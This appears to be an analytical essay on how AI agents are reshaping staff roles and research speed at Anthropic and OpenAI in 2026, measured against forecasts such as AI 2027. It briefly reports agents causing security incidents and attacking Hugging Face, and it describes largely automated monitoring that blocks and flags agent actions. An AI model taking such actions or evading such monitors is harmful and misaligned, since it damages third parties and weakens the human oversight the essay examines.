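Employees have responded to the large volume of output with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. They also write specifications for groups of agents, set one agent to review another's output, and give agents performance reviews. Meta-work accounted for 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. These shares of sessions may not match the shares of people's working time.

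Agents are also bad at indicating what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as desperately as they would with a cut finger. Hochstein relates this to an old finding from automation research that a machine needs some model of people's goals and current situation to work well with them. Some employees have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. If it works, each person can direct more agents without reading any faster.

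The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Meetings tend to multiply when a company nearly triples in size, and Anthropic has been hiring many people for jobs that involve more meetings. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical employees who don't manage anyone. In the 2025 survey, some engineers said they collaborated less and asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. If both findings hold, employees ask each other for less help with code but spend more time deciding together what to do.

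Anthropic has 17 engineers for each product manager, and the ratio has been rising. This surprised Hochstein, because one would expect a company to have more product managers when deciding what to build takes up more of the work. Perhaps engineers who no longer write much code have taken over some of the product managers' decisions.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic discourages work in unlogged meetings and private messages because agents can't follow it. This gives employees a reason to write down their decisions and the arguments behind them. These written records help today's agents carry out instructions. They could also be the kind of record an AI would need to learn judgment, although the study doesn't mention any plan to use them that way.

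Employees don't seem to have gained much free time. They start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, and one described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. This resembles Amodei's idea that the remaining 10% of a job grows to fill the day.

### Hiring for judgment

Anthropic's interviewers now write more about technical applicants' autonomy and judgment and less about their expertise in a particular field. The share of assessments that mention skill with AI tools rose from about 5% in 2024 to 15% in 2026 for technical applicants, and from 7% to 28% for other applicants. One hiring manager expected Claude to remain better at some fields than others, and so wanted people who could switch between fields.

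This only partly fits Autor and Thompson's view that workers need more expertise once automation removes the simpler tasks. At Anthropic, agents have taken over coding and debugging, but they apparently also supply some of the specialist knowledge that used to distinguish an expert. One interviewee said that Claude's help for performance engineers, who make software run faster, almost overnight changed what the company was looking for.

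The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Clark's "intuition" is close to what forecasters call research taste, so a lab may already be paying more for taste while it still hires thousands of people.

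People usually develop judgment by doing the kind of work that Anthropic now gives to agents. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Some of Anthropic's engineers said in 2025 that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, so even the juniors who are hired may learn less from the people around them.

A single lab can avoid this problem for years by hiring experienced people from other companies. It also has little reason to train juniors if it expects AI to acquire judgment before they do. The drop in the junior share could therefore mean that a lab believes human judgment will soon be obsolete, or that it is too busy to train anyone.

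### From old jobs to new ones

Anthropic's employees have so far been more likely to change jobs within the company than to lose them. Those who had been there for at least a year were 50% more likely to move between departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. One product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, such as the greetings that Claude's users see. In spring 2026 the team built a system that let agents write these texts, then began writing prompts and tests for Claude instead.

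That team found new work close to its old work. Others may not, and Anthropic is developing an early-warning system that uses changes in productivity, AI use and demand for labour to identify jobs at risk. Amodei recommended roughly this kind of reassignment in January. Reassignment does not help people outside the company, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

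A larger reassignment followed security incidents involving Anthropic's own agents. In August 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3% of its staff, to work on security, reliability and privacy. In this case, agents created more work for people.

This doesn't mean Anthropic needed more employees in total, since the engineers moved from other work. The company could presumably spare them partly because agents had made the remaining product engineers more productive. It may move them back once the urgent problems are solved, or give much of the security work to agents, as OpenBrain does in September 2027.

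### Whether agents will do the reviewing

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) described the need for people as either a bottleneck that slows productivity gains or a "force multiplier" that keeps everyone employed. Both can be true for a while. If one employee keeps six agents busy, hiring another puts six more to work, so the new employee is worth more than before. But this also gives labs a strong incentive to save human attention.

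Suppose a reviewing agent in the earlier example can handle four of every five requests. Each person could then keep 30 agents busy instead of six. The lab could produce up to five times as much or employ fewer people, depending partly on whether it had enough chips for the extra agents.

Anthropic has already started to automate review, since some of its meta-work is getting agents to check each other. The code-quality results could lead it to automate more. If agents' code is no more likely to be deleted than people's, a manager may reasonably ask why an engineer should read all of it.

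One reason for caution is that errors increase with output. Suppose 1% of results contain a serious mistake and reviewers catch nine out of ten. Of 1,000 results, ten are faulty and one gets through. If output rises to 5,000 and agents review as well as people did, five get through. Agents may catch fewer, because a reviewer built on the same model as the agent that made the mistake could easily have the same blind spot. The 2026 incidents suggest that an agent's mistake can do enough damage to justify a lot of human checking.

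Human review is only useful if the reviewers are good at it. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the engineers and researchers said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude, and some feared losing the skills to supervise it. One engineer told Anthropic about a solution from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, which only someone with experience would have recognized. If experienced engineers become rare, requiring human approval for every important change could add little safety.

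Data on reviews might show whether a lab could soon manage with fewer human reviewers, which headcount wouldn't reveal. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has proposed ways for labs to measure how much agent activity they monitor, how long they take to review it and how often they flag it. These figures would be more useful if labs split them between human and AI reviewers. A fall in the human share with no rise in serious mistakes would suggest that the lab could manage with fewer people reviewing, even if it was still hiring.

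## How far research has been handed over, and which forecast that fits

AI 2027 could be wrong about dates and still be a good guide to what happens to a lab's staff, for example if what happens at OpenBrain in 2027 happens at a real lab in 2029. A lab's AI could also advance on the scenario's schedule while its employees spend their days quite differently from OpenBrain's. A fair comparison therefore starts with how much of the research agents have taken over, then looks at what each forecast expects of the staff at that point.

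Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in September 2026. Each company measured itself and used its own definitions.

### What Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale has six levels, and Mint describes the ones that matter most here:

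| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude did the rating. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), one agent searched internal messages and documents and picked out about 15,000 research activities, a second investigated how each was carried out, and a third assigned the level.

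Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the research was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3, where an agent does much of the work and a person directs it closely.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much changed. If a lot of work sat just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work across it at once. The method may also give AI too much credit, because agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, while researchers can have ideas without recording them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to let AI evaluate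 work that AI produced.

The series is also very short. An S-curve drawn through 1% in March and 26% in August would pass 90% around the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the same data more cautiously. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work resembles what Claude has already taken over. Forecasters who expect people to stay necessary reject that assumption.

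In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If the company's staff grew steadily between the dates in its filing, it had about 4,700 employees then, so there were six or seven agents per employee.

Company-wide monitoring of these agents already depends almost entirely on AI. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Human reviewers would then see about one in every one to two million. Researchers also read results from their own agents.

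### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an AI that could do an intern's research work by September 2026 and one that could do much more by March 2028. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

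Under this definition, people still have to define the task and direct the system. OpenAI says they also set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a model. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a one-line clarification or a redirection away from a hopeless approach. OpenAI doesn't separate the two, but the difference matters for staffing because one person can supervise many more systems if each needs only an occasional short answer.

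Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million. So OpenAI's heaviest users may already cost more in agents than in salary, at least at those prices. ("Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.)

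Agents also seem to have replaced some of the help that colleagues gave each other. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. The support staff moved on to other improvements, which fits the pattern at Anthropic, where people have changed jobs within the company.

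OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. All types grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. People may still do nearly all the planning, but this measure can't show whether they do, because it counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a research direction takes a few sentences, while the code for one experiment can run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would probably be a small share of their tokens.

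Agents' judgment looks less impressive in tests from outside the labs. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran much the same test as Narayanan's team, with unpublished research questions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they do show the division of labour that Owen's interviewees predicted in 2024, with engineering automated first and judgment lagging.

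Sources also disagree about whether agents are getting better at real research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases, so part of any rise could reflect which cases were easy to classify. Researchers also gave agents more ambitious work over time, so success rates could have stayed flat even if agents improved.

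### Whether research has become faster

Agents could do most of the hours of work in a lab without making it much faster, if they mainly do work that was never the bottleneck. For a while, Anthropic estimated a speedup of less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its public risk report from August, in which the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible.

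The newest evidence comes from METR, which had more access than any previous outsider. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

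This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders looking only at public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

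The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two explanations that METR offers for the lower value. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do, which would make the comparison misleading.

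METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

This is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Members of METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret the data, so the figure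 of 2 is best read as an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

Employees report much larger gains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers such polls very weak evidence and had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed the questions.

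Even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't mean that the lab advances 12 times as fast, because people still wait for experiments. Anthropic once observed a productivity gain of about fourfold and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making everyone's work about five times as fast would be enough. If that guess is right and progress has doubled, employees who report a twelvefold gain are overestimating it by a factor of more than two. If Anthropic's old estimate is right, a twelvefold gain is too small to explain a doubling, and most of the acceleration must come from something else. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which fits Redwood's guess better.

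### The comparison with AI 2027

METR measured a speed-up of 2 in October 2026, and AI 2027's multiplier for January 2027 is 3. METR's figure covers all progress in capabilities, including progress from growth in compute, while the multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress is behind the scenario.

AI 2027 assumes that compute growth supplies half of overall progress. If the old rate of overall progress is 1, compute and algorithms each contributed 0.5. For overall progress to reach 2 while compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times their old rate. This matches the scenario's figure for January 2027. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it multiplied the rate of algorithmic progress by 2.6.

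| Overall speed-up | Multiplier if AI caused all of it | Multiplier if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (with other labs' models) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 (METR's conclusion) | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 5 | 4.2 |

These values correspond to points in the AI 2027 scenario from early 2026 to slightly after March 2027. thezvi describes METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario, which seems too confident because the central estimate is roughly on schedule and the low end would put Anthropic most of a year behind.

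The conversion could err in either direction. AI 2027 compares a lab that uses AI with the same lab without it at the same time, whereas METR compares Anthropic with its own past. If ideas have become harder to find since 2025, a lab without AI would now be slower than it was then, and the true multiplier would be higher. If Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, as METR considers possible, the comparison overstates the current speedup. The benchmark index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks AI does best.

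The staff can be compared more directly:

| Stage in AI 2027 | Staffing in the scenario | What the labs report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, multiplier 1.5 | People give agents routine tasks and manage them carefully | Both labs seem to be past this |
| January 2027, multiplier 3 | Every researcher in effect manages a team of AIs | A close match: over 90% of Anthropic's research is at "collaborates" or above, and OpenAI uses 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
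| March 2027, multiplier 4 | Engineers can't compete at coding but stay to manage agents | A partial match: Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but OpenAI's agents often need help with a day's work |
| June 2027, multiplier 10 | Most researchers contribute nothing, and losing all of them would halve the speed of research | No match: nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's research needs more than human supervision |
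| September 2027, multiplier 50 | Nobody can keep up, and people rely on AI summaries | No match, except that AI does nearly all the monitoring of agents |

Lab staff have reached about the stage that AI 2027 forecast for January 2027, perhaps a few months early. The speedup in research may have reached the same stage, but the evidence also fits a lag of many months. Before METR's assessment, it was reasonable to think that researchers had become managers of agents without the speedup that AI 2027 associates with that role, but that is now only one of several possible readings.

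The resemblance to January 2027 is weaker for research taste. Neither lab has published anything comparable to Agent-2's 25th-percentile ranking for taste, and the two results that Kirgis and colleagues' judges rejected give little reason for confidence. McCandlish also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People could be managing agents well before the agents acquire taste, since agents that write code quickly but choose experiments badly need a manager even more.

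The June row allows a rough estimate of how much Anthropic depends on its researchers. If they all stopped work for a week and only the activities that Claude leads continued, about 74% of the research would stop, compared with a 50% loss of speed for OpenBrain in AI 2027's June 2027. The true loss could be larger, because even the work that Claude leads needs a supervisor, or smaller, if the work that stopped was less valuable, but the lab would still lose most of its research.

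In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and concluded that the measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025 onward, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and its idle researchers would appear in about August 2028 instead of June 2027.

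That grade can be right even if Anthropic is now close to the scenario's schedule, because most of the acceleration METR found came after the period the forecasters graded. The forecasters have also shortened their own timelines. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both dates are still later than the scenario's, but both forecasts were made before METR's findings. Kokotajlo's median is also close to OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 for an automated researcher, although OpenAI's researcher would work under human supervision and so might meet a lower standard.

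Slowing down has come up earlier in reality than in the story, where the government and OpenBrain's leaders first vote on it in October 2027. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if labs coordinate on a slower pace. If labs do coordinate, automation figures that level off in 2027 could mean either that agents have reached a limit or that the companies have chosen to slow down.

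### What the other forecasts got right so far

Most of the other forecasts make claims about staff that the record can't yet contradict:

| Forecast | Claim about a lab's staff | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's "country of geniuses" | None, since it describes only the AI workforce | Too vague to test |
| Amodei's last 10% of a job | The remaining work fills people's time, until AI does that too | The first part fits, and the second has no date |
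| Aschenbrenner | A few hundred researchers work at a secure government site by 2027 or 2028 | Not due yet |
| Patel's automated firm | Nobody works there | Too vague to test, because it has no date |
| Takeoff models | None, since headcount is an input | Only their forecasts of progress can be tested |
| Narayanan | People specify, evaluate and control what AI does | Fits so far, although labs have changed faster than most industries |
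| "Big AI" scenario | Agents are unreliable, so people remain essential partners | Fits so far |

Narayanan's forecast and AI 2027 both fit the present because they describe nearly the same job, in which a researcher specifies tasks for agents and checks the results. The forecasts differ on how long that job will last, and evidence from 2026 alone can't show which is right.

The record is more informative about compute. If research needed labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment version, a large increase in agent labour should hardly have helped. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against that view but doesn't rule it out, because the labs have also had more compute for experiments, and OpenAI warns that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

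Chips are already scarce at OpenAI. On August 7 the company restricted work on its new model Astra, and in the following week the amount of computing hardware used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed hardware, so researchers evidently had experiments waiting. In a lab like that, an extra employee who can tell which experiments to cancel is much more useful than one who only adds to the queue.

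Growing headcounts do little to distinguish between these forecasts. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its staff on the payroll even after most of them have become useless to research. Amodei expects people to be busy for as long as they have something to add, and Narayanan expects demand for them to grow. If AI 2027 implied a 90% chance that the leading labs would grow in 2026 and Narayanan's view implied 95%, seeing them grow would shift the odds toward Narayanan's view by only about 5%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

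A fall in headcount would be more surprising, but also ambiguous, particularly at Anthropic after its share sale.

### Measures that would separate the forecasts

Anthropic proposes that labs regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. It has started to do this for all three. In a sample week in July, for instance, about 6% of its research compute went to safety work, as did 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI. These proposals would help a good deal, but the measures were designed to show the pace of AI development, and some would need more detail to be of much use for tracking staffing.

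The automation index would be more useful if Anthropic split it by type of work, because an overall figure of 60% could fit either AI 2027's forecast or Narayanan's view. OpenAI has already sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A lab could rate the automation level of each phase. AI 2027 implies that deciding and designing should follow building within months, because in its forecast research taste is automated soon after coding. Narayanan's view implies that deciding and designing will stay near AL3 for years while the other phases approach AL4.

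OpenAI could also sort interventions by whether they correct a mistake, supply missing information or change the goal. If people no longer need to correct mistakes but still change goals, agents will have become reliable without taking over decisions about what is worth doing. The lab might then need far fewer researchers, because they would have less to check, but research still couldn't go on without them.

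Labs could directly measure how much research still depends on people by letting agents continue while a team takes a week off. When the team returned, it would compare the agents' results with those of a normal week, without knowing which were which. If the agents had produced half as much valuable work, the team would match AI 2027's picture of OpenBrain in June 2027. One week is too short to show whether agents would eventually run out of good ideas, so some teams would have to stay away for longer. The test would cost little compared with the compute that agents use anyway, but a lab would need to be confident that unsupervised agents wouldn't do any damage, and after the events of 2026 it may not be.

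Researchers' time and the lab's spending also indicate how far research has been handed over. If researchers spend more hours each month choosing problems and fewer fixing agents' mistakes, their work is moving towards the part that is hardest for AI. If the hours spent choosing problems also shrink while research speeds up, there may soon be little left for researchers to do. A fall in people's share of spending on research labour would also suggest this, provided that labour includes the chips that run agents but not those used for experiments. Otherwise the share would fall whenever the lab bought more chips for experiments.

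Toner and colleagues' ratio of compute used for human-designed experiments to compute used for AI-designed ones would probably distinguish between the forecasts soonest. Labs allocate scarce chips every week, so the ratio would change long before hiring did, and managers who give half of their experiments to agents' ideas are taking a real risk on the agents' judgment about what to test. The ratio's serious flaw as a public measure is that a lab that knows outsiders are watching can record a researcher as the designer of an experiment when the researcher only clicked to approve an agent's proposal. Outside evaluators would have to trace where the ideas for a sample of experiments came from, which is the kind of access that Anthropic has now promised them.
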